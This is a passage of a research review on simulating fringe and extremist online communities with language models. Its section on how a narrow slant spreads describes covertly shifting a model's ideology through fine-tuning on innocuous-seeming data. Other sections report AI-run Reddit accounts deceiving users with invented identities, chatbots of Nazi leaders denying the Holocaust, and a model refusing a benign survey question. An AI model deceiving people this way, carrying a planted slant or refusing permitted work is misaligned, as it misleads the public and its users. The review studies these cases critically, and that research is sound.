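Wen and colleagues see these results as a sign that prompting helps some communities more than others, but chance may explain much of the difference. Each community had at most 12 posts, one for each month, so a single chance match changes its score by about a tenth. Even a prompt with no effect would produce gains and losses in roughly equal numbers. The losses from the fullest prompt are harder to attribute to chance, because they clearly outnumber the gains for both models.

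The study doesn't show how fringe communities fared, because it publishes no scores for named communities and its authors decline to say which kinds gained or lost. Its selection rules probably excluded many fringe communities. A community had to post regularly about Covid-19 in at least nine months of 2020 and share many of its news articles with other communities. The first rule excludes r/The_Donald, which Reddit banned in June 2020, and the second works against any group that links mainly to its own alternative news sites.

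*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers far more communities, with 12,149 test cases from 6,919 subreddits. Models received a profile of a community and a post, then had to pick the reply the community's members liked best from about four options. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. Many small communities aren't fringe, but most fringe communities are small and would share this disadvantage. Models did better when the profile contained the community's raw conversations instead of a summary.

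Predicting the whole spread of preferences was even harder. The best model scored 0.17 for ranking the replies by popularity, where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relation. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real votes, but it was one of the worst at ranking and named the favourite reply less than 10 percent of the time. A model can get a low divergence by giving every reply a similar share of the votes, without predicting which replies the community prefers.

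### Hostility in the wrong place

A simulated forum may look wrong as a whole even if every post looks right. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated the technology board of Voat, a Reddit-like site that leaned towards the alt-right. They ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 days each, and compared the results with 30 real periods of the same length. They used a model without the usual safeguards because polite models suppress conflict. Each simulated member had one of four kinds of right-wing political leaning, an age, an education, interests and a tendency to be more or less toxic.

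The simulated board was about the right size, with 610 users and 593 opening posts per run, compared with 591 and 569 on Voat. Its average toxicity was 0.143, not far above the real 0.119. But simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were about 0.85 times as toxic as real comments. Real members tended to open threads calmly and get angry in the replies, while simulated members were often angry in their opening posts.

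Tomašević and colleagues blame the personas, the prompts for opening posts and the links they supplied. When they gave the personas neutral descriptions in a shorter test, average toxicity fell by 47 percent, while removing only the political leanings changed little. Much of the hostility therefore came from how the researchers described the members, and removing a model's safeguards does not by itself make the hostile posts it generates realistic. A moderator who used this simulation to decide where to step in would focus on opening posts and miss the hostile exchanges in the comments.

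The simulated board also lacked dominant members. In a typical real period, the busiest 1 percent of users wrote about 30 percent of the opening posts, so roughly six people wrote some 170 of them. In the simulation, the busiest 1 percent wrote about 5 percent. Real members also returned to argue with the same people more often than simulated ones did. The simulated members remembered nothing between actions and saw at most three earlier messages in a thread, so they couldn't carry a quarrel from one thread to the next. On a fringe forum, a few prolific members may set the doctrine and keep old quarrels alive, and a simulation without them would miss their influence even if its individual posts were varied.

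Tomašević and colleagues found that 99.6 percent of the simulated topics had a close match on Voat. The simulated members rarely went off subject, which is unsurprising because the researchers supplied links from Voat and gave the members matching interests. The match rate doesn't measure how much of the real discussion they covered. Each run produced about 24 topics, while a sample of 10,000 real threads contained 140.

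The technology board was one of Voat's more mainstream boards, and the paper contrasts it with boards on politics and conspiracy theories. The results therefore apply to Voat's fringe boards only by inference. Tomašević and colleagues expect larger or more varied communities to be harder to simulate because they depend more on memory and repeated contact between members.

### Experts and machine-written extremism

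*Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele et al., 2024) is the oldest of these comparisons and the only one that uses extremist texts directly. The researchers had specialists judge paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and posts in the style of incel forums, some genuine and some written by a model. The specialists had published research on the language of these groups. The surveys first ran in 2022, with models now several generations old.

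*Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide from CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, reports how specialists judged fake and genuine Islamic State paragraphs. When the specialists did not know that any text was machine-written, they attributed the fake paragraphs to the Islamic State in 87 percent of their judgements and the genuine ones in 86 percent. When they knew that some texts were fake, they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

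The model did not usually write this well. Much of its output was plainly not credible, and its texts made less sense as they got longer. The researchers had also trained the model further on the groups' own writing. De Kock and colleagues found that without such training, Llama 3.3 misread common incel expressions. Newer models stay coherent for much longer, so the 2022 results may underestimate what a model could do now.

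The surveys show that a language model can imitate a paragraph well enough to fool specialists who know the style. But these specialists judged single texts and were not members of the group, so their judgments are not evidence that a model can simulate the group.

### What a record of posts leaves out

Comparisons with real posts assume that the posts represent the community, but most members of most forums write little or nothing. If six people write almost a third of a board's opening posts, a simulation that matches the posts heavily reflects those six. They may be angrier and more doctrinaire than the members who only read, in which case an accurate simulation of the posts would make the membership look more extreme than it is. The studies also select among the people who post. The X study required at least 50 past tweets, and Wen and colleagues kept only the highest-voted comments,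 which excluded views that the community voted down.

Lin and Wei's benchmark has the advantage of using votes, which include some people who never post. But outsiders can vote too, and Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the number of each. Moderators also delete posts, often the most hostile ones. If the deleted posts are missing from the researchers' data, a sanitized simulation will seem more accurate than it is.

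Programs that score tone may also miss hostility expressed in a fringe group's own vocabulary, as Llama 3.3 did with incel posts. They would then score the real forum as milder than it is, so a simulation full of plainly worded abuse might appear too hostile even if the real members were more hostile.

Another problem is that the posts may have been in the models' training data. The comments Wen and colleagues collected all date from 2020, long before the Gemini models were trained, and the r/The_Donald threads date from 2016. A model might have memorized a thread, or it might draw on later reports of how an event turned out, which the original commenters didn't have.

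Lin and Wei looked for signs of this by having models identify a community from a post, its replies and the votes. GPT-4o got 84 percent right, and it kept 92 percent of that accuracy when the researchers removed the votes and left only the text. It therefore relied mostly on the topic, the wording or its memory of the thread, and hardly at all on what the community preferred. The test can't separate memory from ordinary knowledge of what each community talks about.

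Having seen the real posts in training should normally raise a model's score, so it casts more doubt on successes than on failures. Gemini's failure to place its sarcasm correctly still counts even if the model had seen some of the real comments. A cleaner test would compare a model's accuracy on posts from before and after its training data ends. The posts in Lin and Wei's benchmark run from December 2020 to September 2025, past the end of the training data for the older models they tested, so researchers could already use it for this comparison.

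## Training on a community's own words

A prompt can show a model a few dozen of a community's posts, while fine-tuning can train it on millions. In *CommunityLM*, a forerunner of today's community models, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained two copies of GPT-2, a small base model, one on Republicans' tweets and the other on Democrats', with about 4.7 million tweets each. They prompted each copy with openings such as "Joe Biden is the", collected 1,000 continuations and averaged how positive they were. They used these averages to predict which party's members had rated each of 30 people and groups more warmly in a 2020 survey. Over five runs, 97.33 percent of the predictions were correct, or about 29 out of 30.

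The test is easier than it sounds, since naming the Democrats every time would have scored 70 percent, and searching the tweets for a surname and averaging the tone of the matches got 28 of the 30 right. Between 65 and 70 percent of the tweets the models generated appeared word for word in the training data, so what looked like a model's opinion was often a copied tweet. Jiang and colleagues, who used ten training passes, suggest using fewer to reduce the copying.

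Fine-tuning can also restore hostility that a prompted assistant leaves out. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". The odds that a sentence was negative were 82 percent higher for "they" than for "we" before training on partisan tweets, and 550 percent higher afterward. When the researchers removed the flattering "we" sentences and the hostile "they" sentences from the tweets, GPT-2's bias fell to about its original level. The human figure, 69 percent, comes from general web text, so it can't be used to tell whether the trained models were as hostile as the partisans or more so.

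### Six communities on diet and body image

Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, fine-tuned models on tweets from online communities, including one known as "pro-ED". Its members treat eating disorders as a way of life and swap advice on fasting. Under this report's definitions, they are fringe but not extremist. The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users, posted between October 2022 and March 2023, by searching for terms related to eating disorders, dieting, weight-loss drugs and opposition to diet culture.

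To identify the communities, the researchers built a network linking users who retweeted each other, then used an algorithm to find clusters with many links inside and few to the outside. GPT-4 summarised 200 posts from each of the 20 largest clusters. The researchers then merged similar clusters into six communities: pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED), its critics (anti-ED), keto and diet, body image, healthy lifestyle and weight loss, and weight-loss drugs. This method doesn't require anyone to declare membership, but it misses people who only read posts.

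Next they removed links, hashtags and emojis, and kept at most 10,000 original tweets per community, choosing those most predictable to a model trained on ordinary tweets. This gets rid of garbled text, but it probably also favours tweets that sound like everyone else's over those full of the group's own words. Some of the group's distinctive language may therefore have been lost before training began.

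The researchers paired each tweet with an instruction such as "What would you tweet?" and added 52,000 general examples so that the model could still follow other instructions. They then trained one copy of Llama 3 for each community, which took about three hours on four processors. Each copy wrote tweets on 27 topics, such as fasting and binge eating. The researchers deleted any that closely copied a training tweet, a step that *CommunityLM* did not include. For comparison, an unmodified Llama 3 wrote tweets after reading a prompt with 250 of the community's tweets, each cut to 20 tokens.

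| Test | Tweets in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| How well a classifier named the community (F1 score, 1 is perfect) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Pairs in which an expert preferred the tweet, out of 300 | 52 | 248 |
| Distance from real tweets, pro-ED | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Distance from real tweets, anti-ED | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Distance from real tweets, weight-loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting on most measures. But the classifier identified the correct community for 74 percent of real tweets, so the imitations were probably still harder to classify than the originals. The expert compared machine-written tweets only with each other, so a preference in 248 pairs doesn't show whether members would accept the preferred tweets as coming from one of their own.

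For the weight-loss drugs community, fine-tuning more than doubled the distance. Chu and colleagues don't explain this exception. By their count, none of that community's 10,000 training tweets contains the word "Ozempic" or "Wegovy", probably because the cleaning removed them along with the hashtags. The model therefore had to write about the drugs without training on tweets that named them. This can't be the whole reason, because the other communities' training tweets hardly mentioned the 27 topics either. One published example from the community reads like an advertisement for diet pills, and if many of its tweets are advertisements, the community may be a poor target for imitation.

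The real tweets with the highest toxicity scores came from the anti-ED community, so a moderator who relied on those scores would act against that community first.

Later studies suggest that fine-tuning improves the form of a text more reliably than its meaning. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the replies of 3,800 users in each of three languages, then tested them on 650 other users. In English, the trained models' replies came slightly closer in meaning to what the users had written. In Luxembourgish, for which models have little training text, one model's replies shrank from three times the length of the real ones to almost exactly the same length, but all three models' replies moved further from the real ones in meaning. A fringe vocabulary resembles a language with little training text, so a model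 might learn a forum's slang without learning what its members would say.

*RedditPersona* gives a reason to distrust the classifier test, because text that is easy to trace to a community may be a caricature of it. The study sorted the users of 112 subreddits about urban life into groups in five different ways and trained a model on the groups from each. Sorting users by subreddit produced the text that a classifier could most easily trace to its community, but also the text least like real posts overall (0.079 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Sorting them by the content of their posts produced the least traceable text and the most realistic (0.205).

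### A questionnaire that no member answered

Chu and colleagues then gave their six models a standard screening questionnaire for eating disorders. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers kept the most common answer. The main score averages five answers about weight, each converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The pro-ED model's most common answers were that it worried about its weight a little less than other people (25), was moderately afraid of gaining three pounds (50), had last dieted about six months ago (33.3), cared about its weight more than about most things (66.7), and sometimes felt fat (50). These average 45.0.

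The keto model scored 33.3 and the other four between 13.3 and 16.7. Chu and colleagues point out that this order matches what the communities post. But no member of any community filled in the questionnaire, so nobody knows whether the real pro-ED score is 45 or 85. The earlier tests don't settle this, because they measured how the models write tweets, and the experiments with dissenting personas showed that a model's free text and its multiple-choice answers can disagree about half the time. The order is also weak evidence that the models are accurate, because the researchers had named the communities after reading summaries of their posts and could have guessed it without a model.

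The individual answers also raise doubts. The pro-ED model seems sanitized even after training on the community's tweets, since people who trade fasting tips are unlikely to worry less about their weight than others do. The keto model usually answered that it had never been on a diet.

Some of the study's published classifications don't follow from the models' published answers. The anti-ED model's usual answer about gaining three pounds was moderate fear, which meets the study's criterion for fear of weight gain, but the results mark the criterion as unmet. The keto, body-image and healthy-lifestyle models gave identical answers about vomiting, laxatives, exercise and fasting, but the study classified only the keto model as at risk on those questions.

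Keeping only the most common of 50 answers also erases disagreement, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that describing a community as a whole leaves out its minorities.

*COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, used a language model to supply the missing answers. GPT-4o read posts from several Reddit communities, including one for people with eating disorders and one for anarcho-capitalists, who want to replace the state with markets. It then wrote questions and, for each question, one answer per community. Some of these were used for training and others for testing. A fine-tuned model that does well on this test has learned to agree with GPT-4o's reading of the posts. Human annotators checked the answers, but they could not supply the views of members who never posted. The training data also has no examples of members disagreeing, because it includes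 only one answer per community to each question.

Chu and colleagues consider it impractical and possibly unethical to screen members of such communities directly. As a partial check that avoids this problem, the researchers could ask volunteers from the keto or body-image communities ordinary questions about food and exercise and compare their answers with the models'. If the models failed this check, researchers should not rely on the pro-ED score.

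### Life stories written by a base model

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, try to simulate real people more closely without collecting anyone's posts. They give base models open-ended questions from an American oral-history project, and the models make up an interviewee's answers one at a time, with the whole interview so far as context. A second, assistant model rejects any answer that contradicts an earlier one or contains stray web text, and the base model answers again. This produced about 40,000 life stories of roughly 2,500 tokens each.

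To simulate a particular survey, the researchers pair its respondents with the invented people. Each invented person first answers a demographic questionnaire several times, which gives a probability for every answer. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, scores the match between respondent $i$ and invented person $j$ as

$$w_{ij} = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_{jl} = t_{il})$$

where $t_{il}$ is the respondent's real answer on trait $l$ and $d_{jl}$ the invented person's. Take a Republican woman in her sixties. If an invented person gives those three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.36. The procedure either gives each respondent the best match or pairs everyone off so that the scores add up to as much as possible.

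The tests measured what American partisans believe about each other. One covered how a party's members and its opponents rate that party's morality and intelligence, another whether partisans expect each party to subvert democracy for its own benefit, and a third how partisans think the other side sees them. Insiders and outsiders answer these questions differently, so a persona built from outsiders' stereotypes should fail the tests. Such questions therefore test a simulation of a distrusted group better than policy questions do.

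Kang and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding assistant models. When assistants wrote the life stories, the people in them were mostly young professionals in jobs close to the technology industry. DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer a survey question about closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party. Another model answered according to its own standard of responsibility instead of its assigned life story. In the dissertation, Kang argues that much of the reported failure of simulation comes from telling an assistant to play a person, not from language models in general.

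The table shows results for the ratings of Democrats. I is the gap between the parties' ratings, and II is Cohen's $d$, which divides that gap by the spread of the answers. Dividing I by II therefore gives the spread.

| Answers from | I. Gap | II. Cohen's $d$ | Spread (I ÷ II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral (base), list of demographic facts | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
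| Mixtral (base), long life story | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o (assistant), story plus expert summaries | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |

The long life stories nearly doubled Mixtral's gap, though it remained smaller than the real one. GPT-4o produced the same gap, but its answers varied less than half as much as people's, which is strong flattening. The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between base models and assistants, because GPT-4o also used a different method.

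Longer stories and the consistency check both improved the match. Adding the check cut the distance from people's answers by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans. The match was closer for Democrats than for Republicans in most settings. On subverting democracy, for instance, Mixtral reproduced 0.386 of the 0.445 gap for Democrats but only 0.214 of the 0.398 gap for Republicans. Shorter life stories from an earlier method reproduced more of the Republican gap, 0.335.

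Kang and colleagues did not simulate any fringe groups, and they matched people on age, education, income, race, gender and party, none of which identifies such a group. A researcher could ask all 40,000 invented people whether they refuse every vaccine and keep those who do. If such people make up one in a thousand adults, and base models generate them at that rate, about 40 would remain.

### How a narrow slant spreads

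Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's opinions on others. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that 100 openly ideological examples were enough to shift a model's opinions on unrelated topics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, July 2026) showed that the examples don't have to be openly ideological.

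Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, answered in dry academic prose from either a right-leaning or a left-leaning position, with no mention of parties or politicians. Another model then rated the trained models' answers on other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, on a left-right scale from 0 to 1. On average, the right-trained model had moved 0.186 to the right and the left-trained one 0.168 to the left. The right-trained model also preferred starboard to port 58 percent of the time, up from 47 percent before training.

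Putting five of the training examples in a prompt produced most of the shift on economics that fine-tuning did, but little of the right-trained model's shift on other subjects. Graham and colleagues suspect, but haven't established, that during fine-tuning a model infers what sort of person would write the examples and then answers everything as that person.

If they are right, the inferred person is a stereotype. A model trained on 100 chats that favoured country music scored 0.65 on a test for hard-right statements, up from 0.09 for the original model, though real fans of country music hold all kinds of political views. Similarly, a model trained on the invented forum of parents who refuse vaccines would have posts mostly about vaccines to learn from. It would have to guess the parents' views on crime, school lunches or architecture, and it may base those guesses on a stereotype.

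In the experiment closest to training on a community's own words, Graham and colleagues trained a model on 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety. On a scale from 0 to 1, its credulity rose by 0.88 on health, but also by 0.77 on hiring and 0.71 on architecture. Its mathematics score fell by 16 percentage points and its answers to control questions also shifted, so part of the change may be general damage to the model.

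Some spread would be faithful, since people who hold one unorthodox belief tend to hold others. Graham and colleagues compared their models with the original model, not with people, so they can't tell how much of the shift is exaggeration. The shift was much smaller in Gemma 3, an open model, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of general training data halved the left-trained model's shift and removed most of the right-trained one's. The 52,000 general examples in the eating-disorder study may therefore have protected those models from a similar shift, though the study didn't test them on unrelated subjects. Researchers could run such a test by comparing a community model's views on housing, for example, with what the same users wrote about housing elsewhere.

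### Consent, surveillance and harmful text

The people whose tweets trained these models never agreed to it. Many wrote under pseudonyms about diagnoses, body weight and private struggles, and Chu and colleagues warn that someone could identify them by piecing these details together. The researchers anonymised the tweets before training and promise to share code and generated tweets only on request. Anonymising offers less protection when a model repeats its training text, as the *CommunityLM* models did, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence. In their study, He and colleagues left out posts that users had already deleted, but this does not protect people who delete a post after training, because the post has already influenced the model's parameters.

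A community model doesn't identify individuals, but a judgment about a community can affect all of its members. Chu and colleagues describe the likely harms: platforms might ban people who are not ill, advertisers might target people who are, and members who expect to be watched might censor themselves or leave a place where they find support. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes using *CommunityLM* more widely, to map partisan worldviews by place. A government that lists legal-aid groups as extremist could use the same method to anticipate its critics' arguments.

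A faithful model of a pro-eating-disorder community must also be able to write posts that encourage starvation. People who want to provoke or deceive can use the same ability. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model on partisan Reddit threads, and it wrote provocative comments that readers often couldn't tell from human ones. A laboratory that withholds its code does little to prevent such misuse when others can train a similar model in a few hours.

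The argument for building such models is strongest where other ways of studying a community are most harmful or least practical. Anorexia is among the deadliest mental disorders, and taking part in pro-eating-disorder spaces raises a person's risk of illness. Surveying members might harm them, and many would refuse. A clinician with a good simulation could study how the community talks a newcomer out of seeking treatment, without joining it under a false name.

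That benefit depends on accuracy, which nobody has established for the pro-ED model, and people lose some privacy as soon as researchers collect their posts. It seems defensible to keep such a model inside a laboratory and use it to suggest ideas that clinicians then check with people who have recovered. It does not seem defensible to use its questionnaire scores to decide which communities a platform should restrict, even with the human review that Chu and colleagues recommend, because a reviewer would have nothing to check the scores against. The life-story method intrudes less because researchers don't need to collect new posts, although its base models were trained on text from people who weren't asked either. Jiang and colleagues call their model an entry point to a community's perspective and no substitute for engaging with its members.

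## When simulated people stand in for real ones

Polling companies, political campaigns and app developers already use simulated people, and the results reach people who can't check them against the real group. Most documented uses concern the general public. The ones closest to fringe and dissenting communities are an experiment that planted invented dissenters on a debate forum and an app with chatbots of Nazi leaders.

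### Polls

The polling company Gallup is testing simulated respondents with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel gave in-depth interviews. Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that software agents use these interviews, along with ordinary survey answers, to predict how people would respond to a new question. In early tests on the general population, the agents' answers were close enough to people's for Gallup to continue, and they were closest on subjects the interviews had covered. Gallup still plans to measure how well the agents reproduce the answers of subgroups, how fast accuracy falls on other subjects, and how quickly the agents go out of date.

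Gallup hopes the method might one day model groups that are hard to reach. But a panel of a thousand would include very few members of a small community. Those few would have agreed to join a pollster's panel and complete a long interview, so they would probably be unrepresentative of a community that distrusts pollsters. For now, Gallup keeps simulated answers out of its published population estimates and promises never to present them as human.

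In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a company that simulates respondents, and the article didn't mention that the respondents were language models. The result might well be true, but parents who refuse vaccines would probably be in the minority that distrusts doctors, and a simulation could miss that minority entirely and still find that most people trust their doctors.

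Around the same time, a firm called the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 real people. If a pollster simply pooled two such groups, and 12 percent of the real people but none of the agents held a particular view, the combined figure would be about 9 percent. The poll would also look more precise than it is, because the margin of error is 4.4 points for a random sample of 487 and 5.1 points for one of 373. The hybrid design described earlier avoids this.

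*Marginal Moments*, by the polling company Ipsos, describes a more modest use, in which five AI personas followed a British general election campaign. After reading statements by local candidates, four of the five preferred a candidate from a party they had not favoured before. Ipsos cautions that personas can't fully replicate human decisions and says they are mainly suited to early creative work. One would also expect this much switching from models that give way too easily to other people's opinions.

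### Focus groups

In a focus group, typically six to ten people discuss a subject while a researcher watches. Political parties could now use language models to simulate one in hours. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a party may do so, based on the purpose of the group, how serious an error would be, and how closely real data constrain the simulation.

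| Purpose | Internal brainstorming | Limited, reversible decisions | High stakes, such as paid advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing messages | Prompted personas will do | Personas built on data about real voters, preferably corrected by some | Simulation corrected by real people, and live tests before anything runs |
| Learning how voters reason together | Human group | Human group | Human group |

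Novelli and colleagues think simulated discussions suppress minority views because models agree too readily and seldom produce rare opinions. In an earlier study they cite, simulated participants kept repeating opinions and soon ran out of new ones. Novelli says in Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026) that models imitate average behaviour well and outliers badly, although outliers often shift what other people think. The Democratic pollster John Hagner has heard people at industry meetings complain that they could not get simulated voters to be as racist, sexist or negative as real ones.

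Human focus groups suppress dissent too. A confident speaker can dominate, and people hide opinions they expect the others to dislike. Novelli and colleagues suggest ways simulation could help, such as simulating different mixes of participants before recruiting anyone, to see which mixes risk silencing somebody. They also describe placing an AI participant in a real group to argue for a minority position that nobody present holds. The group then hears the position, but in the model's version. If that version is a caricature, researchers will record how participants react to the caricature and may mistake this for their reaction to the minority.

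Simulation also makes it easy to repeat a test until it gives the desired answer. If a weak message has a 20 percent chance of winning any one simulated group, a faction that runs ten groups has an 89 percent chance of at least one favourable result. Human groups take weeks to organise, which limits such repetition. Novelli and colleagues also worry that strategists who stop listening to live voters will lose the skill of interpreting them, such as telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Their paper argues for these rules without testing them, and its example campaign is invented.

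The paper would forbid three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on them, refining messages meant to keep a group from voting, and polishing disinformation. The first ban would not protect a movement that has no party, such as parents who refuse vaccines, although campaigns could simulate such a movement just as easily to attack it.

### Invented dissenters on Reddit

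Researchers at the University of Zurich had simulated people argue with Reddit users who did not know they were talking to AI. They used the forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, AI-run accounts left more than 1,700 comments there, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a domestic violence shelter worker, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first guessed the other person's age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts. Search Engine Journal lists another comment that accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths.

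The account that opposed Black Lives Matter posed as a dissenter within a minority. The movement has real Black critics, who have their own reasons. The account wrote "as a Black man" that being Black was an ideal subject for a "victim game", and hinted that non-Black media owners had spread the movement. Criticism of a movement is more persuasive when it seems to come from someone the movement speaks for, so the account borrowed credibility from real dissenters without consulting any.

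The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had also checked every comment for harm before posting it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the reply from the forum's moderators that observing a community is different from manipulating it. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, and the study then went beyond that.

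The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to stop publication because it judged the risks minimal and the findings important. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

According to the draft paper, the models persuaded people better than humans do. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. That doubt may harm real dissenters most. A Black critic of Black Lives Matter who posts on the forum has an unusual combination of identity and opinion, and readers now have a reason to suspect that he is a bot.

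### Nazi leaders who apologise

In January 2023 an app for chatting with historical figures drew attention because it included senior Nazis. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reports that Rabbi Abraham Cooper objected that the chatbots expressed remorse the men had never shown. According to The Jerusalem Post, the chatbots of Heinrich Himmler and Joseph Goebbels also denied that the two men had taken part in the Holocaust.

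Expressing remorse plainly sanitizes the person being simulated. The denial is a worse error in Himmler's case, because in October 1943 he told SS officers about the extermination of the Jews and praised them for carrying it out. A pupil who questioned the chatbot would miss the conviction that made him dangerous, and might come away believing a denial that Holocaust deniers still repeat. The app's listing advertised a realistic conversation, though a notice at the start of each chat warned that it might not be historically accurate. Few people signed up, so the direct harm was probably small. Members of a fringe group can complain about a bad imitation of themselves, but here the people who had reason to object were the victims' descendants and those who speak for them.

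### Minority opinions in summaries

A model can also affect how a minority's views reach an audience when it isn't simulating anyone. Governments that consult thousands of citizens may use a model to summarise the replies. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well such summaries cover minority opinions. The opinions came from real people, so any that were missing from a summary were lost in the summarising.

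The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's. Language models (eighteen in the wider study) summarized the opinions. A separate program, trained on ratings by 4,500 people, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. All the models represented self-described minorities less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers suggest that the models overlooked minority opinions on tariffs because there were so few. The best and worst models' scores differed by only about 0.05 to 0.1, so belonging to a minority could matter about as much as which model wrote the summary.

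The researchers also identified minorities by having a program pick out opinions unlike the others on the same side or subject, such as one person's support for tariffs because they restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. Fewer than one in ten of the people whom either method counted as a minority were counted by both. Some people felt isolated though their opinions were fairly common, and others held unusual opinions without knowing it.

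The scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), and some gap is reasonable because a fair summary gives a rare opinion less space than a common one. The study scored only summaries by models, so it can't show whether a human official would have done better. It does show that a government can consult a dissenting group and still read less of that group's views, which would make such consultation a poor remedy for the gaps left by simulated polls. Fringe communities may fare even worse, since their views are both rare and hard to state politely, but the study did not examine them separately.

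### What readers come to believe

Most people already misjudge groups they oppose. The political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found in 2018 that Americans thought 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent did, and that 32 percent of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when about 6 percent were. In a 2019 study by More in Common, an organisation that works on political division, Democrats and Republicans each thought that about 55 percent of the other side held extreme views, when about 30 percent did.

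Ahler and Sood also told some partisans the true make-up of the other party, and those partisans then saw its supporters as less extreme. A caricature of a group might have the opposite effect and make readers overestimate its extremity even more, particularly if they never meet its members. This is an inference, because the experiment only corrected a stereotype.

Readers may also prefer the imitation. Researchers gave a language model short biographies of public figures and had it answer audience questions from *Question Time*, a British television debate. A representative sample of 948 people in the UK judged the impersonations more authentic, coherent and relevant than the speakers' real answers, 404 Media reported. Real people ramble, dodge questions and contradict themselves, whereas the model's answers were closer to what participants expected. Those participants could at least have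 seen the real politicians on television, but few readers have heard a flat-earther speak at length, so they have less to compare an imitation with.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a scholar of political campaigns, told Karpas how such errors could spread. If politicians ask AI what the public thinks and repeat the answer to the public, the artificial opinion becomes part of the reality people respond to. The same could happen with a fringe group if a model has learned about it mostly from its opponents. A campaign could then show those opponents a simulated member who confirms what they wrote.

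These studies don't measure how reading simulated posts affects people's beliefs about the real group. An experiment could give some readers genuine posts by parents who refuse vaccines, others simulated posts, and others nothing on the subject. All would then estimate what share of such parents distrust every doctor and what share would accept a vaccine under some conditions. Researchers could compare these estimates with a survey of the parents. The simulated posts should include sanitized ones as well as caricatures, because a reader who concludes that refusers merely "have some questions" is also misinformed.

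### Whether simulated people should replace real ones

The simplest argument for replacing real respondents with simulated ones is that it saves money, though online panels are already cheap, as Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*. They wrote the report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, and Marlar also works on Gallup's simulations. The savings are largest for people who are expensive to find, but Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models simulate those people least accurately. They call synthetic answers the riskiest of the core uses of AI they consider, especially for marginalised groups and emotionally charged subjects.

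Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, replies that the failures of simple academic methods are weak evidence about a well-funded commercial system. His company uses different models and prompts to make several predictions for each simulated person, then averages them. Averaging cancels errors that vary from one model to another but not errors that the models share, and models that learned about a fringe group from the same newspapers will share many.

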